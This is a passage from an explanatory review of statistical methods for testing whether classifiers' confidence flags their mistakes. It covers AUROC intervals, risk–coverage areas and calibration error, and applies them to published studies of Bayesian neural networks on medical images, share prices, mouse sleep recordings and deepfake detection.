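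Q₁ is the chance that two random mistakes both have lower confidence than one random right answer. Q₂ is the chance that one random mistake has lower confidence than two random right answers. *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods* gives a common shortcut that estimates both from A alone: Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The 95% interval is A ± 1.96 standard errors.

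| Mistakes | Right answers | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| 20 | 1,980 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| 50 | 450 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

With 20 mistakes, having eleven times as many right answers barely changes the interval. A few hundred right answers are enough to show how confidence is distributed among them, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the confidence values that the 20 mistakes happen to have. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many mistakes. Collecting 200 mistakes takes 2,000 labelled cases if the model errs in 10% of them, and 10,000 if it errs in 2%.

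These intervals are approximate. The formula treats the two groups differently, and swapping their roles changes the first interval to 0.59–0.81. It also ignores ties, giving 0.59–0.73 for the example's positive answers, while a calculation that allows for ties gives 0.61–0.71. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the individual scores, on 40 data sets from a program that searches for drug molecules. The standard errors agreed closely, and differed most on the two data sets with the fewest active molecules, eight and sixteen.

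The same formula gives the number of mistakes a study needs. If there are nine right answers for every mistake and the true AUROC is 0.6, a test needs about 75 mistakes for an 80% chance of a significant result. To show that confidence is nearly useless, with an AUROC interval that lies within 0.45–0.55, a study needs at least 140 mistakes. These numbers apply to each predicted class separately, so 75 false positives don't help to compare true negatives with false negatives.

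Medical test sets can fall far below this. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* used a test set of 50 patients, 12 of whom had malignant tumours. The study notes that a sensitivity of 91.7% has a 95% interval from 61.5% to 99.8% in a group this small. A model with that sensitivity misses one of the 12 tumours, and no statistic can show from a single case whether the model tends to assign lower confidence to the tumours it misses.

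Cochran had a similar problem with one model, for which a second warning sign from the earlier study flagged about three of 500 answers. These were ten percentage points more accurate than the rest, with an interval from −26 to +78. Cochran rightly described this as a lack of statistical power and drew no conclusion about whether the sign works.

### Cases that are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that the cases are independent. Ten scans of one patient are not independent, because whatever misled the network about the first scan will probably mislead it about the rest. 200 mistakes carry about as much information as 36 independent ones if they come from 20 patients, ten from each, and the correlation between mistakes from the same patient is 0.5.

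The bootstrap can account for this. It draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes the AUROC, repeats both steps a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *pROC*, a statistics package, draws 2,000 such sets by default and keeps the size of each group fixed. When cases cluster, the analyst should draw whole clusters, such as patients, hospitals or photographs, and keep all the cases in each.

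This problem is extreme in *ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026), where networks label every pixel of an aerial photograph as shadow or background. A test set of 150 photographs contains 22 million pixels, and treating these as independent would make almost any difference significant. Mittal and colleagues instead compared accuracy photograph by photograph and resampled the photographs.

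The bootstrap over cases also leaves out variation from the model itself. A Bayesian neural network's probabilities change slightly when the user draws new weights, and can change more after retraining. When Mittal and colleagues retrained their networks from other random starting points, the networks' loss of accuracy in an unfamiliar city had a standard deviation of 0.24 to 4.26 points, depending on the network and the city. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured this kind of variation in language models that state their confidence, by redrawing the models' answers to the same questions. The AUROC was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.01 on 1,351 maths problems, and 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.08 on 60 competition problems. The 0.08 does not include the further variation that would come from using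 a different set of 60 problems. Cochran's intervals have the reverse limitation, because they come from resampling the problems with only one run of each model. A study of a Bayesian neural network should both resample patients and repeat the analysis with several trained networks.

Two measures of uncertainty from one network, such as confidence and mutual information, are tested on the same cases and the same mistakes, so their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to allow for this correlation. Allowing for it usually narrows the interval for the difference between the AUROCs. An analyst using the bootstrap computes both AUROCs on each resampled test set and records the difference.

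### Comparing models of different accuracy

This pairing does not work for two different networks, because they misclassify different inputs. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that their error-detection AUROCs should not be compared directly.

Suppose model A makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers and has an AUROC of 0.70. Model B makes the same 100 mistakes plus another 100, and gives the new ones lower confidence than any other answer. If the old mistakes still rank as before, B has an AUROC of 0.85. But B is worse for its users, because 100 mistakes remain after they recheck its 100 least confident answers, compared with about 75 for A if A's confidences follow bell curves. Jaeger and colleagues note a similar weakness in the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which a model can raise by making mistakes that are easy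 to detect.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) replies that models like B are artificial. Among the 523 image classifiers it tested, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence against a general tendency for less accurate classifiers to have higher AUROCs, but it does not rule out the problem for a particular pair of models.

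The risk–coverage curve, whose area (AURC) Fadli and colleagues used in the Indonesian study, also takes the model's accuracy into account. It plots selective risk, the error rate among the most confident answers, against coverage, the share of cases those answers make up. At full coverage, selective risk equals the model's overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses random ordering as the baseline, whose expected curve is flat at that rate. The more the curve drops as coverage falls, the better confidence identifies mistakes.

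When answers tie, *ShiftGuard* (2026) calculates AURC from the average risk over all their possible orders, so the result doesn't depend on their order in the file. This gives an AURC of 0.079 in the 1,000-case example, compared with 0.175 for a random order.

Cross-validation tests each of several networks on a different part of the data, and pooling their predictions needs care. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) recalibrated each of its five networks separately, so a confidence of 0.9 from one is not quite comparable with 0.9 from another. According to the study, AURC for the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five networks' values. The separate values also show how consistent a difference is across networks.

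AURC weights very confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model gives 20 answers and one is wrong. AURC is 0.180 if the mistake has the highest confidence, 0.130 if it has the second highest, 0.038 if it is tenth and 0.033 if it is eleventh. Moving the mistake down one place therefore changes AURC ten times as much at the top of the list as in the middle. This follows from the formulas in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), which give the mistake at rank r among N answers a weight of 1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/N. Among 1,000 answers, a mistake at the top counts as much as about eleven in the middle.

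Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a different area to correct this. They divide the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all cases, including those the model declined to answer. They call the result generalized risk, and the area under its curve is the AUGRC. In the 20-answer example, moving the mistake down one place lowers the AUGRC by 0.0025 wherever it starts. The AUGRC is exactly half the reweighted area used earlier to check the Indonesian results. In terms of the accuracy a and the pooled error-detection AUROC,

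AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

AUGRC is half the probability that the more confident of two random answers is a mistake. A higher AUROC or a higher accuracy always lowers it. Model A has an AUGRC of 0.032 and model B has 0.044, so the measure correctly ranks A as better.

The choice between the two areas affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image collections, and on five of them the three best methods changed when AUGRC replaced AURC. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout had a better AURC than the score of a network trained to abstain, although that network had higher accuracy and a better ranking. Its AURC was worse because a few of its 446 mistakes were very confident. The photographs behind such mistakes were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so AURC was partly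 measuring errors in the test data.

AUGRC is the better measure for comparing methods in general. When the share of cases the model will answer is already known, the selective risk at that coverage is more useful, and ShiftGuard reports it at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Neither AUGRC nor AURC distinguishes between kinds of mistake. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one makes more serious mistakes. Both measures also pool the predicted classes, which can hide differences between them. In the aerial photographs, the rise in AURC in an unfamiliar city came almost entirely from shadow pixels and was 24 times smaller for the background.

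### Mistakes made with high confidence

Single figures such as the AUROC and AUGRC don't show how many mistakes a check of low-confidence answers would miss. A report can also give the share of all mistakes that had a confidence of at least 0.9. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is a good template for reporting this share. It tested whether Jev, the model from the Indonesian language test, and four similar "decision models" could tell if a text contained a hallucination, such as a false claim or a contradiction. The 9,852 test items covered five types of hallucination. The paper compared the decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model that stated its own probabilities.

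For each model and type, Liu and colleagues reported the error-detection AUROC, a 95% bootstrap interval and the calibration error. The models' AUROCs, averaged over the five types, were between 0.67 and 0.73. Every interval was above 0.5, so confidence always carried some information about which classifications were mistaken. The models had similar average AUROCs, but their shares of confident mistakes differed widely.

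| Model | Share of all answers with confidence of at least 0.9 | Share of mistakes with confidence of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Clef | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88% | 69% |

The two columns are best read together, because a model that is rarely confident will make few confident mistakes even if its confidence is uninformative. If confidence carried no information, the columns would be equal. A user who rechecked every answer below 0.9 would review 12% of GPT-6 Sol's answers and miss 69% of its mistakes. With Clef, the same rule would miss 10% of the mistakes but require reviewing 75% of the answers.

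The template lacks separate AUROCs for the two verdicts, which would show whether confidence helps to find the kind of mistake that each model mostly makes. Liu and colleagues pooled the verdicts, although their models erred in opposite directions. When judging whether a text agreed with its source, Perplexity's decision model and GPT-6 Sol had the same balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and falsely flagged 3.2% of the clean texts, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and falsely flagged 28.8%.

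### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping answers into bins by confidence and plotting each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram should also give the number of answers in each bin. Liu and colleagues left out bins with fewer than 25 answers, which is a low minimum. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a binomial test to check whether a proportion differs from its expected value. They cite a bound under which reliably detecting a gap of ten percentage points in one bin takes about 185 answers, and a gap of five points takes about 740. Their networks predict quantities, but the same calculation applies to the accuracy of a bin.

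The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in the diagram, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy of bin − mean confidence of bin|

Small samples inflate the expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.8, it will get eight right on average, but seven or nine are also common. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy in a bin of ten answers, and about 0.01 in a bin of 1,000. An ECE of 0.08 from a hundred test cases may therefore come from a perfectly calibrated model.

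Binning can also hide real errors because, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes, opposite errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.72 and are right 62% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.78 and are right 88% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although the confidence in each half is off by ten points.

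Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, explain that no method can reliably estimate the true calibration error, however large the sample, without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence. If each confidence value occurs only once, as with most Bayesian neural networks, accuracy could jump up and down between neighbouring values without this being detectable in the data. Their alternative, which needs no bins, sorts the cases by p, subtracts p from each label (1 or 0), multiplies each difference by that of the next case, and averages the products. For a calibrated model, the average is zero apart from chance. If p is 0.2 too high for two neighbours, the product of their differences averages 0.04. On average, this measure never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it comes close when accuracy changes smoothly with confidence.

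Most published work still uses the binned ECE, so a study should at least check that its conclusions don't depend on the bins. Liu and colleagues recalculated the ECE with 15 bins, with bins of equal size and with a correction for bias, and the ranking of their models didn't change. They also reported the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the true labels on the log-odds of p. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. The median slope was 0.96 for Clef and 0.36 for GPT-6 Sol.

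The Brier score needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with resolution and accuracy, so it is useful only as an overall check alongside the separate measures.

Calibration needs to be reported separately, as a small change to the 1,000-case example shows. Suppose the model's probabilities of 0.6 become 0.8 and those of 0.9 become 0.97, while the labels and all other probabilities stay the same.

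| | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.047 |
| Brier score | 0.123 | 0.131 |
| AUROC, predicted positives | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| AUROC, predicted negatives | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.765 | 0.72 |
| AUGRC | 0.049 | 0.056 |

The model is now overconfident about its positive answers, but they are still in the same order, so neither within-class AUROC changes. The pooled AUROC falls because positive answers now rank above negative answers that are more often right. Positive answers at 0.8 are right 60% of the time, but they rank above negative answers at 0.7, which are right 70% of the time. An analyst who looked only at the pooled AUROC would conclude that the model had become worse at ranking its answers, when recalibration could repair its only fault.

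The ECE also needs to be calculated separately for each predicted class. It is 0.157 among the 300 positive answers and zero among the 700 negative answers. The pooled value of 0.047 averages over both groups, so it is too low for a doctor with a positive result and too high for one with a negative result.

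## What have tests of Bayesian neural networks found?

Bayesian neural networks are usually more uncertain when they are wrong, but how much more varies greatly by task. In some tests on medical images, rechecking the most uncertain cases catches more than half of the mistakes. In a test on share prices, confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. Ordinary neural networks also tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a Bayesian network must be compared with an ordinary one to show what its distribution over weights adds.

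### Early results on medical images

Leibig and colleagues trained their network on 35,126 photographs of the retina and measured its uncertainty by the standard deviation of its dropout samples. The network classified about 87% of the 53,576 test photographs correctly. When they referred the most uncertain 20% of the photographs for further inspection, accuracy on the rest rose to at least 90%. Referring photographs at random left accuracy at 87%. The 95% intervals of the two strategies did not overlap even when they referred fewer than 2% of the photographs.

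Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019), in *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, ran a similar test on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 close-up photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. They tested on a fifth of the images and measured uncertainty by predictive entropy. Their best network was right 83.6% of the time after averaging ten dropout samples. Its accuracy on the remaining images rose to 90% when they referred the most uncertain 25%, and to 95% when they referred 40%.

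The accuracies and referral rates are enough to estimate how many mistakes each referral caught.

| Test | Cases referred | Error rate, all cases | Error rate, remaining cases | Error rate, referred cases | Share of all mistakes referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 20% | 13% | 10% | 25% | 38% |
| Skin lesions | 25% | 16% | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| Skin lesions | 40% | 16% | 5% | 34% | 82% |

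The retina figures are slightly pessimistic because the reported accuracy was at least 90%. Even so, more than half of that network's mistakes were probably among the photographs it would have classified on its own. If uncertainty followed bell curves of equal width for correct and mistaken classifications, the retina figures would correspond to an error-detection AUROC of about 0.68, and the skin figures to between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the row.

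The skin study gives referral rates of 25% and 40%, but its discussion section gives them as 20% and 25%. The higher rates fit its other results better. At the entropy threshold that leaves 95% of the remaining answers right, more than 80% of the mistakes were on the uncertain side, whereas referring only 25% of the images would have caught about 77% of them.

The skin results also differ between types of lesion. Mobiny and colleagues compared the entropy of right and wrong answers for each type with the Kruskal–Wallis test (equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test for two groups). The difference was significant for five types, but not for melanoma, the deadliest of the seven, or dermatofibroma, a benign nodule. Referring uncertain images did not improve accuracy for these two types either. The test may have missed a real difference in a type with few images, but a clinic couldn't rely on this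 network's entropy to find missed melanomas.

Pooling the lesion types probably makes the overall separation look better than it is within each type. Types with lower accuracy had higher average entropy, and so did most types with few training images, so some of the difference in entropy between right and wrong answers reflects which types are harder to classify. The analysis also grouped images by their true type, which a doctor doesn't know, instead of by the predicted type.

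### Almost no separation in share prices

Magris and colleagues got a much weaker result with a Bayesian neural network for share prices. The network used the list of outstanding buy and sell orders to predict price movements over the next ten changes to that list. The researchers averaged over 50 weight samples for each of 150,418 test cases, and the network was right 77.4% of the time. Its mean confidence was 0.55 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones, and the medians were even closer, at 0.515 and 0.500.

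The study doesn't report an AUROC for error detection, but its cumulative curves show that it can't have been above 0.59. The AUROC exceeds 0.5 by the average gap between the curves for right and wrong answers, measured at the confidences of the wrong answers, and that gap was never more than nine percentage points. With about 34,000 wrong answers in the test, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to be of much use for finding wrong answers.

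The gap in probability between the top two classes was somewhat more informative, averaging 0.30 for right answers and 0.22 for wrong ones. But this gap varies over a wider range than confidence does, so the larger difference in averages doesn't necessarily lead to better ranking.

The network's confidence was also far too low. It averaged 0.54 over all the answers, 23 percentage points below the accuracy. Most of the answers were predictions of no movement, usually with a probability near 0.5, and these were right 79% of the time, although Magris and colleagues describe a typical probability of about 50% as a "wildly uncertain" situation for an investor. Predictions of no movement were least reliable when their probability was highest. The network gave "no movement" a probability above 0.75 in only 20 cases, and the price moved in 15 of them.

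### Is an ordinary network just as good?

The simplest alternative to a Bayesian measure is an ordinary network's highest softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that this probability tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones in image, text and speech tasks. A Bayesian neural network therefore has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than this probability does to justify its extra computation.

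The retina study did include such a comparison. Referring the 30% of photographs with the highest standard deviation raised the AUROC for detecting disease from 0.889 (95% interval 0.885–0.892) to 0.918 (0.914–0.922). Referring photographs based on the ordinary softmax output gave no consistent improvement. Leibig and colleagues concluded that the dropout measure captures uncertainty better.

However, the AUROC for disease is a poor way to judge referral, because it can fall even when the referred cases are the ones most likely to be misclassified. In the 1,000-case example, the least confident answers are the 200 with p = 0.6. Referring them raises accuracy from 82.5% on all cases to 88.1% on the rest, but the AUROC drops slightly, from 0.867 to 0.863. Many of the referred cases are positives that the model ranked above most negatives, so referring them removes correctly ordered pairs. The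 softmax output may therefore be better for referral than the comparison suggested. Error rates on the remaining photographs would have been a fairer test.

The same study shows that using a better network can improve detection as much as referring the most uncertain photographs. Besides their own network, which has dropout throughout, the researchers tested one from a competitor who had done well in the contest that supplied the photographs. That network has dropout only in its final layers and combines information from both of a patient's eyes. Without any referral, its AUROC for detecting disease was 0.911, about the same as the first network's after referring 20% of the photographs (0.908). For detecting moderate or worse disease, both figures were 0.947.

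Jaeger and colleagues later tested Monte Carlo dropout and several other methods on a range of image collections, including images unlike the training data. The softmax probability of an ordinary network performed best overall, which further weakened the case for special measures.

The share-price study suggests that Bayesian averaging may change little partly because the sampled networks usually agree. All 50 chose the same class for 96% of the test cases. A typical sampled network and their averaged prediction were both right 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.2% for an ordinarily trained network. Averaging had more effect with Monte Carlo dropout, raising accuracy from 58.1% to 63.8%, but this was still far below the ordinary network's accuracy.

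An ordinary network, like a Bayesian one, gives each class a probability, and Magris and colleagues use those probabilities to draw the ordinary network's calibration curves. Their argument that an ordinary network leaves an investor blind to uncertainty is therefore too strong. An ordinary network does not measure how much its probabilities would change under other plausible weights, but in this test those changes were small.

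Two studies from 2026 compared methods on astronomical data, but neither settles whether a Bayesian network's confidence separates correct classifications from mistakes better than an ordinary network's. Barton and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout made their classifier of spectra about one percentage point more accurate but no better calibrated. On real spectra, the calibration error was 1.78% for the ordinary network, 1.80% for dropout, and between 2.2% and 2.9% for the variational networks. Dropout with 100 samples took 0.85 milliseconds per spectrum, compared with 0.012 for the ordinary network. The 40 million spectra expected from the survey would therefore take about nine and a half hours instead of eight minutes on the same graphics card, which is still practical.

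Barton and colleagues also report that the Brier score and the negative logarithm of the true class's probability sharply separate right answers from wrong ones. They infer that confidence is a reliable guide to correctness, but both scores are calculated using the correct label, which guarantees most of the separation. In the study's examples, the network's confidence was high for some ordinary galaxies that it wrongly classified as having an active nucleus.

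In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) compared Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and a hybrid method on a classifier that separates real changes in the sky from faults in telescope images. The hybrid's calibration was competitive with that of the ensembles, which need far more computation. They also found that uncertainty is highest near the boundary between the two classes. This is reassuring, but an ordinary network's confidence is also lowest there, so the finding doesn't show that the Bayesian methods provide extra information about mistakes.

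### Nine methods on sleep recordings

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough recent comparison in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained networks to classify each four-second window of brain and muscle signals from mice as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They used 169 recordings of 24 hours each for training and another 36 of the same kind, with roughly 780,000 windows, as the familiar test set.

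They also tested the networks on 50 recordings that differed from the training data: 28 of mice with narcolepsy, 10 of normal mice from two other laboratories (4 from one and 6 from the other), 4 of mutant mice and 8 of rats. All except the narcolepsy recordings were also made with different electrodes. These differences are closer to what a laboratory would meet in practice than the artificial noise that many image studies add.

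The researchers used two network designs. U-Sleep is a convolutional network adapted from human sleep research, and CNN-GRU adds a component that carries information from one window to the next. For each design, they compared an ordinary network with nine methods. Six of these explore the surroundings of a single trained solution. Two of the six are variational inference and the last-layer Laplace approximation, both described earlier. The other four are:

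- **Variational gradient descent** is a simpler form of variational inference that learns only the centre for each weight and uses one fixed width for all of them.
- **Stochastic weight averaging (SWA)** continues training, saves the weights at 200 points and averages them into a single network.
- **SWAG** fits a bell curve to those saved weights and samples from it.
- **Langevin dynamics** adds random noise to the training steps and keeps 30 of the weight settings it passes through.

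The remaining three methods are a deep ensemble, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG, which all combine ten separately trained networks. MultiSWA first applies SWA to each network, and MultiSWAG takes 30 samples from a SWAG bell curve around each of the ten.

On familiar recordings, the best methods raised accuracy modestly, from 93.8% to 95.6% for U-Sleep and from 94.6% to 95.5% for CNN-GRU. On the shifted recordings, accuracy was lower and the methods differed more. The researchers ranked the answers by predictive entropy and measured the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). In the table below, "relative AURC" is the AURC divided by the error rate, which is the AURC that a random order would give. Lower values are better, and a value of 1 means that entropy is no better than a random order at separating correct answers from mistakes.

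| Method | U-Sleep error rate | U-Sleep AURC | U-Sleep relative AURC | CNN-GRU error rate | CNN-GRU AURC | CNN-GRU relative AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 15.4% | 0.054 ± 0.015 | 0.35 | 13.6% | 0.055 ± 0.017 | 0.40 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 15.4% | 0.054 ± 0.015 | 0.35 | 13.6% | 0.055 ± 0.017 | 0.40 |
| Variational inference | 14.9% | 0.052 ± 0.013 | 0.35 | 12.6% | 0.050 ± 0.009 | 0.40 |
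| Variational gradient descent | 17.9% | 0.076 ± 0.069 | 0.42 | 12.1% | 0.049 ± 0.026 | 0.40 |
| SWA | 14.2% | 0.049 ± 0.019 | 0.35 | 14.1% | 0.064 ± 0.025 | 0.45 |
| SWAG | 13.3% | 0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.31 | 13.2% | 0.052 ± 0.015 | 0.39 |
| Langevin dynamics | 13.2% | 0.041 ± 0.005 | 0.31 | 12.8% | 0.042 ± 0.013 | 0.33 |
| Deep ensemble | 11.0% | 0.027 ± 0.005 | 0.25 | 12.0% | 0.036 ± 0.006 | 0.30 |
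| MultiSWA | 11.2% | 0.028 ± 0.004 | 0.25 | 14.2% | 0.055 ± 0.006 | 0.39 |
| MultiSWAG | 11.1% | 0.026 ± 0.004 | 0.23 | 13.2% | 0.048 ± 0.004 | 0.36 |

Every method, including the ordinary network, separated right answers from mistakes to some degree. The ordinary network's AURC was 60% to 65% lower than a random order would give.

For U-Sleep, all three methods that combine ten networks improved on the ordinary network, and their intervals lie entirely below its interval. MultiSWAG's interval, for example, is 0.022 to 0.030, while the ordinary network's is 0.039 to 0.069. None of the six methods built on a single solution has an interval entirely below the ordinary network's. For CNN-GRU, even the deep ensemble's interval (0.030 to 0.042) overlaps the ordinary network's (0.038 to 0.072), so its apparent advantage is less certain.

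As in the Indonesian study, some of the improvement in AURC may come from higher accuracy rather than better ranking. MultiSWAG cut U-Sleep's AURC by about half, but also cut its error rate from 15.4% to 11.1%. If confidence followed one bell curve for correct classifications and another for mistakes, and separated the two as well as before, the lower error rate alone would have reduced the AURC to about 0.037. The actual AURC was 0.026, so roughly three fifths of the improvement could come from accuracy and the rest from better ranking. For CNN-GRU's deep ensemble, a little over a third of the improvement could come from accuracy. These are rough estimates from averages over five groups. An error-detection AUROC for each group would have separated the two effects, but the study doesn't report one.

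The relative AURC shows the same pattern. Variational inference lowered the error rate of both designs but left their relative AURC at 0.35 and 0.40. Last-layer Laplace matched the ordinary network's results to the last reported digit, perhaps because 3.5 million training labels leave little uncertainty about the weights of one small layer. Combining separately trained networks improved ranking most clearly, which is consistent with the explanation that methods confined to one solution miss much of the disagreement between solutions.

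Extra sampling around each of the ten solutions had mixed effects. On CNN-GRU, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG were among the most accurate methods for familiar recordings. On shifted recordings, both had a higher AURC than the plain deep ensemble, and the intervals did not overlap. A laboratory that chose its method by accuracy on familiar recordings would therefore have picked one that was worse than the plain ensemble at finding mistakes on shifted recordings.

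The intervals show how much the results change when the researchers retrain the networks, but not how much they would change with other animals. Each group counts equally in the averages, so the 22 recordings in the four smaller groups have 80% of the weight in every average. For the combined methods, the researchers drew sets of ten from the same pool of 20 networks, and they warn that the resulting intervals are probably too narrow.

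Variation between training runs also matters for interpreting the gains. The ordinary U-Sleep's interval of ±3.5 percentage points in accuracy comes from five training runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points between single runs. Someone who trains only one network might therefore get a poor one. Combining ten networks protects against this, whether or not one regards the ensemble as Bayesian.

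### Calibration, ranking and unfamiliar data

The sleep study also shows that one can learn little about ranking from calibration. Variational inference raised U-Sleep's calibration error from 1.7% to 7.3% on familiar recordings and from 7.7% to 10.0% on shifted ones, but its AURC on the shifted recordings was about the same as the ordinary network's. Sørensen and colleagues also recalibrated the ordinary networks by temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. This reduced U-Sleep's calibration error on the shifted recordings slightly, to 7.2%, and left the AURC of both designs unchanged.

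They also split predictive entropy into expected entropy and mutual information, and repeated the ranking with each. For U-Sleep's deep ensemble, the AURC was 0.027 with predictive entropy, 0.031 with mutual information and 0.033 with expected entropy. For CNN-GRU's ensemble, the values were 0.036, 0.041 and 0.037, in the same order. Mutual information was slightly better than predictive entropy for four of the CNN-GRU methods, by at most 0.003. All these differences are well within the intervals, so splitting the entropy brought no clear benefit for finding mistakes.

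Another test measured how well a recording's average entropy predicts whether it comes from one of the shifted groups. Most of the Bayesian methods did better than the ordinary networks. The AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.83 for U-Sleep with MultiSWA or MultiSWAG, and from 0.75 to 0.85 for CNN-GRU with MultiSWA.

Methods that were good at recognising shifted recordings were not always good at finding mistakes. CNN-GRU with MultiSWA recognised shifted recordings better than the other CNN-GRU methods, but its AURC was the same as the ordinary network's. Somnotate, an older program that is not a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.86 for shifted recordings, but its AURC of 0.072 was one of the worst in the study. Paplhám and colleagues found the same thing in tests on images.

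The results for damaged signals were even more uneven. In the four smaller groups, human scorers had flagged windows with artefacts, such as those caused by interference. U-Sleep's ordinary network gave these windows slightly lower entropy than clean ones, so its AUROC for detecting them was 0.44, worse than chance. Langevin dynamics raised it to 0.66. MultiSWA raised CNN-GRU's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.71.

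### Windows on which the human scorers disagree

Two people independently scored every recording in the four smaller groups. Sørensen and colleagues calculated accuracy against each scorer and averaged the two results. When the scorers disagreed about a window, any answer counted as an error against at least one of them, so these windows added errors that no network could avoid.

The ordinary networks' predictions were already more uncertain on windows where the scorers disagreed. U-Sleep's average entropy was 0.48 on those windows and 0.22 on windows where the scorers agreed. Its AUROC for detecting disagreement was 0.76, and CNN-GRU's was 0.75.

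Bayesian averaging took more computation but did not reliably improve on the entropy of an ordinary network as a guide to human disagreement. Across the nine methods and both designs, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.77. The deep ensembles reached 0.77 and 0.76, within the ordinary networks' intervals of ±0.02, and some methods had a lower AUROC than the ordinary network.

Mutual information distinguished mistakes from correct classifications less well than total entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.69 for both deep ensembles, as expected if the signal itself is ambiguous. Expected entropy did better for U-Sleep's ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.80 ± 0.01, just outside the ordinary network's interval. For CNN-GRU's ensemble, its AUROC was 0.77 ± 0.01, which overlaps the ordinary network's interval, so the researchers conclude that splitting the entropy gives no consistent improvement.

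### Deepfakes from unfamiliar programs

Sleep recordings from another laboratory still show the same three stages, but a detector of fake videos faces a more severe change whenever someone releases a new program for making fakes. Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, converted several detectors into Bayesian neural networks by variational inference. Their main collection contains 1,000 real videos and 1,000 fakes from each of five programs, and they used 30% of it for testing.

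Converting a network to a Bayesian one sometimes made it much less accurate. With all five kinds of fake in both the training and test data, the accuracy of EfficientNet, a general image network, fell from 99.4% to 90.9%. Even with a perfect ranking of its mistakes, the Bayesian version would have to refer about 8.5% of the cases before its remaining answers were as accurate as the original network's. Another image network, ResNet18, improved from 94.1% to 95.3%. FakeCatcher, which looks for traces of a heartbeat in the face, fell slightly, from 96.1% to 95.8%.

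In a harder test, Kose and colleagues trained three Bayesian detectors without the fakes from one program, then tested them only on those fakes. The table gives each detector's accuracy, which here is the share of those fakes it caught, and its average predictive entropy. The third detector analyses small movements of the face.

| Program left out | ResNet18 accuracy | ResNet18 entropy | FakeCatcher accuracy | FakeCatcher entropy | Motion detector accuracy | Motion detector entropy |
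|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 97.8% | 0.074 | 96.1% | 0.143 | 93.9% | 0.236 |
| Face2Face | 91.3% | 0.179 | 70.3% | 0.219 | 64.5% | 0.271 |
| FaceShifter | 46.8% | 0.246 | 71.9% | 0.231 | 82.2% | 0.271 |
| FaceSwap | 18.3% | 0.193 | 83.4% | 0.225 | 52.0% | 0.256 |
| NeuralTextures | 70.9% | 0.252 | 67.9% | 0.215 | 69.8% | 0.253 |

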